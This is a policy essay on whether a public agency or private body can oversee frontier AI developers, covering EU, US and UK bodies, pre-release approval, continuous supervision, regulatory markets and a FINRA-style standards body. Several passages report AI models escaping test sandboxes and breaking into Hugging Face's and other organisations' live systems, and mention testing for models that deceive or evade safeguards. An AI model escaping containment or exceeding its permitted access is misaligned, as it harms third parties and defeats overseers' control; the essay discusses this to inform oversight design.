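# Can an independent external regulator keep pace with frontier AI?

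## What keeping pace would require of a regulator

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build these models, release new ones every few months, and know far more about them than outsiders do. One of the main disputes in AI policy is whether a public body independent of those companies could follow their work, test it, and step in when necessary. People in this dispute often mean different things by "regulator", "independence" and "keeping pace".

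### Who builds frontier models, and how

Frontier AI is part of a wider category, general-purpose AI. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses this term for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts. The same model may write a letter, fix a program and answer a chemistry question. The EU's AI Act also uses the term, and puts extra duties on the makers of the most capable models. Which models count as "frontier" keeps changing because newer models soon overtake the best ones.

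Few companies develop frontier models. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in agreeing to let the US government test their models before release. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counted those five as every major American frontier developer. A looser count gives about a dozen worldwide, based on Bengio and colleagues' finding that 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models. More companies make general-purpose models of any strength. In August 2026, EU officials wrote to more than 30 companies about missing summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

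A model passes through several stages, and outsiders could examine it at any of them. Developers first train it on very large amounts of text, code and other data, which takes weeks or months of computing. They then refine it for particular kinds of work, a step known as post-training. Bengio and colleagues note that a growing share of the improvement now comes from this step. Next the company tests the model and often uses it in-house to write code or help with research, while the public has no access to it. This is called internal deployment, and some models are never released beyond it. A company can release a model as an app or a paid service on its own servers, where it can still alter or withdraw the model, or as "open weights", files that anyone can download and that the company cannot recall. After release, developers update the model, sometimes substantially.

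Lawmakers have to decide which of these steps trigger a duty. The European Commission considers a model to be the same model at every stage of its development, so one set of duties applies throughout its life. The American AI Security Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced in November 2026, would instead require a government review before a model's first release and another after any substantial modification, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

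AI models can also cause harm before they are released. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped the closed environments where it was testing their hacking skills and had broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). A regulator that examined only finished products before release could easily have missed this.

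### Regulators and evaluators

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) uses the agency to show how different things are in AI. There, testing and regulation are mostly separate jobs. An evaluator tests models or examines companies but has no legal power to compel anything, while a regulator can legally demand information, set or apply rules, and order changes or impose penalties.

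An evaluator can do very good work without affecting decisions. In 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The department's testing centre had apparently examined the technology only days before it went offline. Yet Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found little sign that those tests had influenced the decision, and attributed the decision to a contest among people the president listens to.

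That centre is one of three public bodies that any discussion of the subject has to reckon with.

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is part of the US Commerce Department, which founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed it CAISI, and gave it its current name in autumn 2026. It cannot compel anyone. NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, provides for "voluntary agreements" with developers and lists no power to force a test.

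The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that has tested frontier models since its creation in November 2023. It cannot compel anyone either, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes it as relying on the companies' goodwill.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, it has had the power to request technical documents, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

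Only the AI Office, then, is a regulator in the full sense, and its powers reach a long way on paper. Under *Article 92* in the European Commission's published text of the Act, officials may evaluate a model when a company's documents leave them unsure whether it has complied, or when they want to investigate a large-scale risk. They may ask for access down to the source code, and a company that refuses faces a fine. Under *Article 93* of the same text the Commission may ask a company to restrict a model, withdraw it or recall it. (For open weights, a recall would presumably do little about the copies already downloaded.)

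The American and British bodies have only the access that the companies and current politics allow. In September 2026, reports appeared that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until an American review was done. By October, UK AISI was testing the latest generation again, according to a British minister cited in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how long any arrangement will last.

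Some do not see the missing powers as a defect. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends making UK AISI an independent technical body at arm's length from ministers, but not a regulator. A US House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to put the American centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), though a firmer legal footing would not by itself give the centre power to compel developers. The American AI Security Act would create such a power, but it would require developers to open their models to the National Security Agency, the electronic intelligence service, rather than to CAISSI.

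### External and independent

An external regulator is not part of the company it regulates, so a developer's own safety team doesn't qualify, however conscientious it is. To be independent, the regulator must also be one that companies cannot steer through money, jobs or favours. Politicians may write its law and appoint its head, but they must not direct its findings from day to day.

A body can pass one of these tests and struggle with the other. CAISSI is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, but two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to a November 2026 ABC News report. The AI Office is external to every company it oversees, but it is part of the Commission, whose members are political appointees, so it lacks the distance from politics that a central bank usually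 has.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The worry that technology outruns the law predates the current AI boom. Larry Downes argued in his 2009 book *The Laws of Disruption* that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change in small steps. In 2011, the legal scholar Gary Marchant described a "pacing problem" for regulators, with robotics and biotechnology among his examples. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) applies his idea to AI and notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while Facebook took four and a half years. The models are also improving quickly. Bengio and colleagues report that the coding tasks AI agents could reliably finish roughly tripled in length in the year to February 2026.

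*The three challenges of AI regulation* (Brookings, 2023) calls the challenge of keeping pace with AI the Red Queen problem, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run as fast as she can to stay where she is. Keeping pace is never finished, because an agency that understands this year's models has to start again with next year's. Brookings also points out that detailed, prescriptive rules worked tolerably well in the history of American regulation because industry changed slowly enough for them to stay relevant.

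David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston, described a related difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody can yet tell what its effects will be. By the time the effects are plain, businesses and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. The writer Adam Thierer considers this little more than the pacing problem restated. But while a faster agency would ease the pacing problem, even one that acted overnight would still face Collingridge's dilemma, because early on it may have no reliable knowledge to act on.

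Bengio and colleagues describe a version of the same problem, which they call the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities grow quickly, while evidence about risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bad rules, like bad technologies, can therefore become entrenched. Collingridge wanted societies to proceed by trial and error, taking steps small enough to correct, keeping designs flexible, and limiting the consequences of mistakes. He rejected both waiting and banning new technologies until someone proved them safe. His approach assumes that someone monitors the trials and learns of errors in time to correct them.

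### Four delays

"Keeping pace" covers several separate things a regulator has to do, and each of them takes time.

Notice delay is the time between an event at a developer and the regulator learning of it. After the Hugging Face break-in, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Some of this delay can arise inside the companies. According to Mondaq, Anthropic discovered that its models had compromised three organisations' systems only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review its tests. A duty to report would not have helped there, because Anthropic had not yet noticed the compromises.

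Evaluation delay is the time a regulator needs to judge a model or practice after learning of it. The American AI Security Act would give the government 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. If the reviewers missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

Decision delay is the time between a regulator's judgement and its binding action. If the AI Office evaluates a model and finds a serious risk, Article 93 allows it to first open a "structured dialogue" with the company. The company may offer to make changes, and the Commission may then turn those promises into a binding decision. The article sets no time limit for the talks and does not take the model off the market while they continue.

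Rule delay is the time it takes to change rules that no longer fit the technology. The AI Act is the standard example. The Commission's 2021 proposal dealt with AI systems built for specific purposes and, as Verfassungsblog recounts, did not define general-purpose AI. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and legislators were still fighting over how to treat such models in the last weeks of negotiation in late 2023. The duties on their makers began to apply in August 2025, and the power to enforce them came a year later, more than three and a half years after ChatGPT. The Hugging Face break-in became public shortly before that power took effect. A European association of small technology firms called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence", in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*.

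A regulator can be slow in one of these respects and quick in another. The AI Office waited years for its powers, then used them within a month. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on the 29th according to Mondaq. The American pattern is closer to the reverse. Congress had passed no law on testing frontier models, but the Commerce Department could still use export controls against two of them.

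Some delays can be longer than others. To stop a dangerous release, a regulator has to notice, evaluate and decide in the time between the model being ready and its release, which may be a few weeks. When an AI agent has broken into someone else's computers, a response may be useful only within hours. Rules can last much longer if legislators write them in general terms, but they go out of date when a new kind of system falls outside their definitions, as happened in the EU. Legislators can also shorten rule delay by letting an executive body amend the details of a law. Verfassungsblog recommends this for the EU and concedes that it somewhat reduces democratic legitimacy, although the Parliament and the member states' Council keep the right to object.

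Closing the gap broadly means either speeding up oversight or slowing down the technology, and people disagree about whether either can work. Some hold that a public agency can keep up if it has the right powers and people; Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for a licensing agency as early as May 2023. Others would leave much of the checking to private bodies, funded by the industry or licensed by the state, under a public authority. A third camp expects any regulator to fall behind. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, said around the time of Altman's request that nobody in government could get AI oversight right. A fourth view is that outside oversight can succeed only if developers slow to a speed outsiders can follow.

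## The case that a public agency can do it

A public agency could examine each frontier model before its release, or monitor the developers year-round. Most people who think an agency can keep up with frontier AI have one of these jobs in mind. The jobs need different powers, and an argument for one often doesn't support the other.

### Approval before release

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay proposing that the United States regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. He compares the models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which the modern economy depends on and which can kill large numbers of people if badly designed or operated. He argues that developers should therefore have to submit their models to technical testing and auditing, and that the government should be able to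 block or reverse the release of a model that fails.

Two years earlier Amodei had thought binding rules premature. By his account, nobody in 2023 and 2024 could say exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a law might have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real dangers. Anthropic had run into this problem with its own voluntary safety policy, where following a fixed list could put 95% of the compliance effort into things that mattered very little. The company backed state transparency laws instead. Amodei now thinks the evidence exists, above all because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model so good at finding software flaws that it posed a risk to banks and critical infrastructure.

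This is one way to handle Collingridge's dilemma. Companies must publish what they know while the risks are vague, and governments legislate once the risks are clearer. But this leaves little time to legislate. Amodei himself fears that governments' early steps are already at least a year behind the technology.

His agency would deal with only four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Its own staff could do the testing, or it could authorise and inspect private testers. The *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay, covers developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would publish a risk report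 at least every six months, tell the agency about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and regularly give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models. The agency would review the criteria for who is covered at least once a year, which should shorten the rule delay.

The framework is milder than the comparison with aircraft suggests, because it doesn't make developers wait for a permit. The agency would look for particular violations, such as a missing report, an evaluator who had too little time or access, or a finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. It could then seek fines, a ban on further releases, or in extreme cases limits on a model already in use. Anthropic adds two optional restraints for lawmakers worried about overreach. The first would require the agency to sue for any remedy, which leaves the decision to a judge. The second would require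 it to rely on an outside evaluator's assessment of the risk instead of its own.

Still, this goes further than what OpenAI proposed eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan cannot block a release.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner whose research helped found modern AI, wants AI companies to carry more of the burden. He made the case on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* in October 2026, according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*. A company must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug in the United States, which he said takes about a billion dollars' worth of work. Financial Express' *‘Same as pharma’* quotes him calling this requirement "the very least we should have for AI".

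Under Hinton's rule, a model stays off the market until the regulator is satisfied, however long that takes. Evaluation is no faster, but the developer bears the delay rather than the public, and this is the best argument for approval as an answer to the pacing problem. Under the American AI Security Act, by contrast, a developer could go ahead if the reviewers missed their deadline.

### What exactly would it approve?

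Sky News Arabia reported two objections to the drug comparison. One comes from Alan al-Qarih, an AI analyst, who says a drug takes ten years to get from the laboratory to the patient, while an AI model is out of date in six months. Amodei's essay partly supports him. It says drugs usually take seven to eight years to get through American and European regulators, and it calls for reforms to shorten that time. But Hinton's principle that the company should bear the burden of proof does not depend on trials of that length. A regulator can apply it and ask for weeks of testing instead of years.

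Elias Khoury, a software developer, asks whether the regulator would approve a model's first release, every major update, or every new use. A medicine's composition is fixed once it reaches the pharmacy, but developers keep updating their models. Anthropic's framework would partly address this by requiring fresh documentation whenever a model is materially more capable than the company's earlier ones in any of the four risk areas, or is released with materially weaker safeguards. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as material, and the developer would know about the change before anyone else.

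The technology investor David Sacks attacked the idea as "a DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with queues. He predicted that models would pile up waiting for approval and that the United States would fall behind China, which would not adopt the same constraints. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. This is a fair answer to the claim that a regulator would hold back the industry, but a weaker one to the prediction of queues, because whether queues form depends on how many reviewers the agency has and how many models arrive at once.

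Other supporters of an agency think Amodei's version is too small. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue that the United States keeps applying laws to technologies and industries they were never meant for, and that every such shortcut makes the next problem harder to fix. One example is the export controls on Anthropic's models, which the Commerce Department imposed in June 2026 and lifted within weeks after informal negotiations. An agency would hardly have acted faster, but they expect it to make regulation more open, accountable and stable, because the rules would rest on a statute rather than a deal with the White House.

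They also want the agency to enforce competition and data protection along with safety testing, since AI companies depend on cloud services, app stores and personal data that Congress never properly regulated. An agency with such a wide remit could neglect the few dangers that need the quickest response, and a bill to create it would probably take longer to pass. But narrow bills have problems too. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a draft, privately shared with lawmakers by Anthropic, that set such a high standard for blocking a dangerous model that critics doubted the government would ever use the power. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of it.

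### Supervising the company

Khoury's question about versions matters much less if the law applies to the developer rather than the model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) recommend that frontier AI statutes cover large developers, not particular models or their uses. The most demanding way to regulate developers is supervision, in which officials with wide access and discretion continually examine a company.

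Peter Wills sets out the legal theory of supervision in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025). Because supervisors have real power and sometimes little oversight, he would use supervision only where no other kind of regulation can do the job, where the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and where supervision could achieve that goal. He concludes that frontier AI meets these conditions. Michael Bennett takes the argument further in *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about how closely and constantly supervisors should follow each firm.

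In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills describes a law that would forbid activities such as training a model above some threshold of computing power unless the company submitted to supervision. Officials would then receive regular reports on the company's work, safety measures and test results, and could ask for more when something worried them. They could also read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview employees at any level.

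Bennett's rule of thumb is that supervisors should see any evidence that the company's own safety team relies on, or ought to. That includes logs of what models produce, with customers' identities removed, the written reasoning that models generate while working on a problem, and versions of a model without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. As tools for examining a model's internal workings improve, supervisors would want full access to those workings too. Bennett would have them work at the company's offices, so that no copy of the model leaves the building. He sees little need for them to look at the training algorithms, which are among a company's most valuable secrets.

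Access on this scale requires discretion, because officials who can ask for anything must choose what to ask for and how to respond to the answers. A supervisor might give informal advice, ask for a change in procedure, delay a release, or, in extreme cases, revoke the company's licence. Wills expects supervision to be gentle in the early years, with supervisors learning how the companies work and passing good safety practices between them. He would have them take a tougher approach only if serious risks or wrongdoing came to light. This is perhaps the most attractive part of the scheme, because a government that starts learning before it has to intervene will be better prepared when evidence of a problem arrives.

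In banking, Bennett explains, the largest firms file some reports daily and others weekly, monthly or quarterly, and supervisors spend most of their time reading them. Software can monitor data in a standard format, as it does with trades on American securities markets. Supervisors also meet regularly with managers and learn things that the forms don't cover. Occasionally, they examine a single subject in depth. They usually start with the company's process for managing risk and check the raw evidence when the process looks weak or an answer seems misleading. At an AI developer, they might audit how the safety team makes decisions, then try to reproduce a test that had a surprising result.

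The last ingredient is a team that works on only one company. Its members get to know the firm's technology, habits and key people. Both sides also know they will be dealing with each other next year, so the company has a reason to be candid and the supervisors have a reason not to waste its time.

Supervision looks strong against the four delays. Officials who are already reading the logs may hear of an incident in days, and they need less time to judge a new model because they know the one before it. They can act without waiting for Congress to amend a statute, and they can see models that the public cannot. Bennett thinks the most serious future risks will come from internal deployment, when companies use their most advanced models for AI research. An agency that waits for a release would not see this use, and it could also have missed the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

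### Bank examiners and resident inspectors

Supervision of this kind already exists in banking and nuclear power. Bennett reports that in 2014 the US Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff working exclusively on each of the eight largest bank holding companies, the parent companies of banking groups. In *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions*, Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues (2017) used the New York branch's records of hours worked in 2014 and found that it had a team of 8 to 21 people for each firm, with an average of 12. The branch also assigned each firm an average of nine specialists in areas such as credit and liquidity risk, bringing the average total to about 21 people. This is slightly above Bennett's range, though the New York figures also covered foreign banks and a few companies that were not banks.

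Within a team, some people follow the firm's finances, others its main lines of business, and others its governance and operations. The head of the team deals directly with the chief executive and the board. Much of this close contact resulted from the 2008 financial crisis. Before a reorganisation in 2011, risk specialists moved from bank to bank as projects required, and fewer than 5% of the risk staff spent most of their time on a single firm. Afterwards, more than 30% did.

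According to the same records, team heads could stay with a firm for five years but left after about 2.3 on average. Rotation helps keep supervisors from adopting the firm's point of view, but it also means that every couple of years dedicated teams lose much of the knowledge they exist to build up. That should worry anyone who hopes to copy this approach in frontier AI, where a newcomer would have several generations of models to catch up on.

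Eisenbach and colleagues leave open whether this effort makes banks safer. The historical record is mixed. A review in American Affairs of *Private Finance, Public Power*, a history of American bank supervision by Peter Conti-Brown and Sean Vanatta, says supervisors have often improved the health of the banking system, but stresses how easily others can reshape supervision for their own ends. Several American banks failed in the spring of 2023 even though supervisors had full rights of access to them, and supervision became, in the words of the former Federal Reserve governor Daniel Tarullo (2026), "a consensus target for blame".

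In nuclear power, inspectors have offices at the plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began its resident inspector programme in 1978, the year before the accident at Three Mile Island. Every plant has at least two resident inspectors, and in December 2022 there were about 150, including some at fuel facilities and construction sites. They visit control rooms, read operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and ask employees about safety concerns. No inspector may stay at a plant for more than seven years.

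Congress worried that a resident inspector could not know enough about every system in a reactor. In an early report to Congress, the NRC agreed, but said that residents were generalists supported by specialists. According to the NRC's *Reactor Inspection Basics*, specialists carry out 10 to 25 routine inspections per plant each year, on subjects such as fire protection and radiation. An agency supervising AI would need a similar arrangement, since few people understand biological weapons, computer security and machine learning equally well.

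An NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had caught problems the plants had missed, including "significant safety findings". This is an insider's account, but it fits the purpose of having someone outside the plant check its safety.

In March 2026 the NRC cut its routine inspections, which it expects will reduce baseline inspection hours by 38%. Each plant keeps at least two resident inspectors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026). The NRC explained that plants had performed better since it introduced its present oversight system in 2000, and that some inspections took a lot of effort and found very little. CNN reported, before the changes took effect, that officials were also trying to meet the Trump administration's goals. Whatever the motive, regulators can inspect less when an industry has a long record of good performance. AI developers have no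 such record yet, so the nuclear cuts are a poor guide to how few inspectors an AI agency could start with.

### Few companies, high stakes

Most industries have no dedicated supervision because it is expensive. Bennett argues that it is worth the expense only when accidents are very harmful and there are few firms to watch. The United States has 54 nuclear plants by his count, and eight bank holding companies under the fullest form of supervision. He estimates that three to six American companies are at the frontier of AI, where the catastrophic risks are.

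Estimates of staffing and cost support him. Five American developers have agreed to government testing, and giving each a team of 21, the New York Fed's average, would take 105 people. The New York Fed's supervision group employed about 675 at the end of 2014. Even if each AI supervisor cost $1 million a year, a team would cost $21 million, or about 2% of a $1 billion AI research and development budget. Regulators in industries like finance usually charge firms for their supervision, so taxpayers would not have to pay.

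These sums leave out the departments of analysts that bank teams draw on and the computing power an AI supervisor would need for its tests. An agency that could pay for 105 experts might also struggle to find them. But cost alone is a weak objection to the principle.

The number of firms may be the weaker of Bennett's two conditions. He admits that AI capabilities have become cheaper to reproduce and that the dangerous ones may spread to many more companies. If a supervisor had to give the same attention to 30 developers, roughly the number that EU officials wrote to in August 2026, it would need 630 people on dedicated teams alone, nearly as many as the New York Fed's entire group. Bennett's fallback is to supervise only the most capable developers this closely and the rest more lightly. That would work as long as the most dangerous models come from companies that are among the most capable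 and within the supervisor's jurisdiction. Sacks's point about China also applies here.

Bennett assumes that the risks from AI are at least comparable to those in banking and nuclear power. *Radical Optionality*, a set of policy proposals for governments preparing for advanced AI, goes much further. It argues that if a change as large as the Industrial Revolution may be only years or decades away, virtually anything governments can do to improve the odds of a good outcome even slightly is worth doing. That would justify almost any measure, so it gives no particular reason to choose supervision. Bennett's more modest premise is more useful. If a failure at an AI company could do as much harm as the collapse of a large bank, a few hundred officials are cheap by comparison. Bennett also notes that nuclear power is arguably over-regulated for the harm it does, because its accidents are so dramatic,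 and that the existing regimes may owe as much to politics as to good design.

### Judging safety without an agreed measure

Banking and nuclear power have established measures of risk. Banks use Value at Risk, an estimate of the most a portfolio could lose over a given period in all but the worst cases. Nuclear engineers calculate core damage frequency, the expected number of serious accidents to a reactor's core per year of operation. AI models have no agreed equivalent, so an opponent of supervision could reasonably ask what supervisors would measure.

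Bennett concedes the difference but argues that the lack of a measure counts against fixed rules more than against discretion. A rule has to specify a test and a passing score, and if the test turns out to be bad, companies will go on passing it while the rule-makers work on a replacement. A supervisor can drop the test the next month and ask for something better.

Banking supports his view more than one might expect. Congress told the agencies to keep banks safe and sound but, as Tarullo points out, never specified how safe. Absolute safety would choke off lending, so even with numbers for the risks, supervisors have always had to decide for themselves how much risk to accept and which practices go too far.

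The reply has a limit, however, because the Federal Reserve looks at more than process. According to Eisenbach and colleagues, it combines its review of a firm's governance and risk management with an independent assessment of the firm's financial strength, especially its capital and liquidity. An examiner who distrusts a bank's managers can check how much capital it holds, but an AI supervisor who distrusts a developer's account would have only less solid evidence, from tests whose meaning the developer could dispute. Bennett has a good case that discretion would work better than rules under these conditions, but we cannot tell from experience with banks whether it would work well enough.

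Outsiders also find it hard to check a supervisor's discretion without a clear standard. A company can call an unwelcome order arbitrary, and the public may never learn that a supervisor has been too lenient. Wills accepts both dangers as drawbacks of the method. Anthropic instead proposes to lawmakers that the agency wait for an evaluator's finding or some other listed violation, rather than act on its own judgement of the risk. Companies would find that agency more predictable, but its staff would have no power to act on a danger they saw if no evaluator had yet reported it.

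## The case for industry-funded or licensed private bodies

Anthropic's framework would let private evaluators do much of the testing under a public agency's oversight. Some people would go further and build the whole system around private bodies. They think the government should decide how much safety to demand, because that is a political choice, and organisations outside government should work out how to check that companies meet that standard. Those organisations can match industry salaries and rewrite a test without waiting for a legislature. In one version, several private regulators hold government licences and compete for customers. In another, the industry pays for a single body and a public agency oversees it.

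### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic have worked out the competitive version in most detail. They first published it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), when GPT-2 was OpenAI's newest language model. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) gives their fuller argument, which starts from two problems. Legislatures and agencies are slow to turn legal requirements into technical ones. Industry is quicker, but relying on it leaves companies to decide questions that belong to voters, such as how much danger to accept in return for faster innovation.

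Under their proposal, the government would set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators, either businesses or non-profits, would develop ways of achieving it and have to show that their methods work before getting a licence. The government would then require AI companies to hire a licensed regulator, though each company could choose which one and switch later. With the government's authorisation, a private regulator could impose requirements and collect fines, so it would have much more power than an evaluator.

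Private regulators are supposed to keep pace with AI because they could make money from better oversight. Companies spend billions on making models more capable because they expect a return, and far less on tools for controlling them. Hadfield and Clark cite a 2024 estimate from Georgetown University that only 2% of AI research concerned safety. If every developer had to buy oversight, anyone who invented a better or cheaper kind would have customers. Investors could back several approaches at once, and engineers who knew how an AI company works could leave to start a firm that checks AI companies. Hadfield and Clark doubt that a government could get the same result by hiring those engineers, because public bodies are bad at taking the financial risks that new technology needs.

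The law would also need less updating because it would specify an outcome. A private regulator could drop a test that had stopped working and try another without an amendment to the statute. In January 2024, Eric Schmidt, who had little faith in the government's ability to oversee AI, called for a market in AI testing companies.

Hadfield and Clark illustrate the scheme with red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Suppose the government wants to stop frontier models from helping terrorists make biological weapons. It announces a date by which every developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, and appoints a group of experts to issue the licences. Nobody yet has a good numerical measure of this risk, so the experts begin with the general principle that a company's testing must justify high confidence that the best-known attacks on a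 model would not give terrorists much help. They re-examine the licensed companies often, and add specific requirements or numbers as they learn what works.

Governments can also move quickly without a market, though. China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, and a national standards committee soon translated them into tests. Developers must keep one bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer and another of at least 500 that it should not refuse. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the first kind and no more than 5% of the second. These are fixed tests, which Hadfield and Clark hope to avoid. They acknowledge how quickly China produced them, but note that nobody knows how they will affect the quality and cost of Chinese models.

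### Competition without leniency

A company that can choose its regulator has a reason to choose a lenient one. *Regulatory Markets* argues that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protect the public, because the government would already have set the required level of protection. A regulator that let its customers fall below that level would lose its licence. The government would check results itself, for example by auditing a random sample of a bank's transactions or trying to hack a drone that a regulator had passed as secure. It might have to watch five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, and each regulator would have a reason to report rivals that cheated.

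The case for licensed private regulators is convincing where the government can count failures. Officials can compare the accident rates of cars under different regulators. They cannot compare regulators by the number of AI-assisted biological attacks, because the goal is to have none, and several years without an attack might reflect good testing or good luck. The government's licensing experts would have to judge the regulators' methods instead. To tell a thorough red-teaming company from a lenient one, they would need to understand the latest models about as well as the companies do, and the difficulty of bringing such people into government was a large part of the case for a market.

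Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still need their own technical experts, though perhaps fewer. They also describe two cases in which delegation failed for lack of oversight. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies rated securities without formal supervision and were legally protected from the consequences of their errors. Before the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the FAA relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft and had too little money to check the company's work. The Boeing case also complicates Amodei's comparison with aircraft.

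A regulatory market also needs enough developers to support competing regulators. Hadfield and Clark say that two or three would be too few, because each regulator should have several clients and a real chance of losing some. If three private regulators served the five major American developers, they would average fewer than two clients each. A regulator that lost one might have to close, which would make it harder to tell a client that its model is dangerous. Hadfield and Clark do not claim that their scheme suits every kind of AI, and frontier models may be among the harder cases.

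### A FINRA for AI

With so few developers, one private body might make more sense than several. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed this in July 2026, using as his model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA also licenses securities professionals and watches the markets daily for manipulation and insider trading. Members' fees fund FINRA, and it answers to a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

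In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis asks the United States to set up a standards body of this kind under federal oversight. Industry would probably provide most of the money, because the body would need to attract some of the world's best engineers and pay for large-scale testing. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. He doesn't say how many seats these members would have or whether they could outvote the companies, which matters a good deal for a body the companies fund.

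The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to test for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. It would also look for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market, whichever country it came from and whether its weights were open or closed.

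Hassabis suggests revising the tests perhaps every quarter and replacing any that have become too easy for models. Developers would help write the early tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret from developers, so that nobody could train a model on the questions, deliberately or otherwise. A body that could replace its tests every three months would have a much shorter rule delay than the EU has had, at least for the technical part of the rules.

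Hassabis's plan to keep updating the thresholds for a frontier model as capabilities grow may work against this. If the thresholds rise with the best models, a model that needed testing one year could fall below them the next, even though it would be just as useful to someone planning an attack. Smaller companies could then build models with the same dangerous abilities and never face a review. The body could avoid this by keeping some thresholds fixed at the level where a danger begins.

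In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said it should take "months" to set up the body and that he hoped to see it working before the end of the year. Starting with volunteers makes that timetable at least conceivable. The voluntary start is also the main difference from Amodei's agency, which could block models from the day it began work, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026).

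### What stands behind FINRA

FINRA is private, but its authority comes from the government. American securities law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it, so a broker that FINRA expels cannot simply carry on. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties, and decades of legislation define what counts as fraud or manipulation. The proposed AI body would begin with none of this. Congress has passed no law that sets how safe a frontier model must be, no agency plays the SEC's role, and a developer that disliked a review could release its model anyway.

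Hassabis partly answers this objection by proposing federal oversight from the start and a compulsory test later. Finding out which tests work before writing them into law also has some merit. But barring a model from the American market would almost certainly take an act of Congress, and a private body can't speed that up by revising its tests every quarter. Until Congress acts, the body would be an evaluator with a larger budget than most, which could still be worth having as long as people don't mistake it for a regulator.

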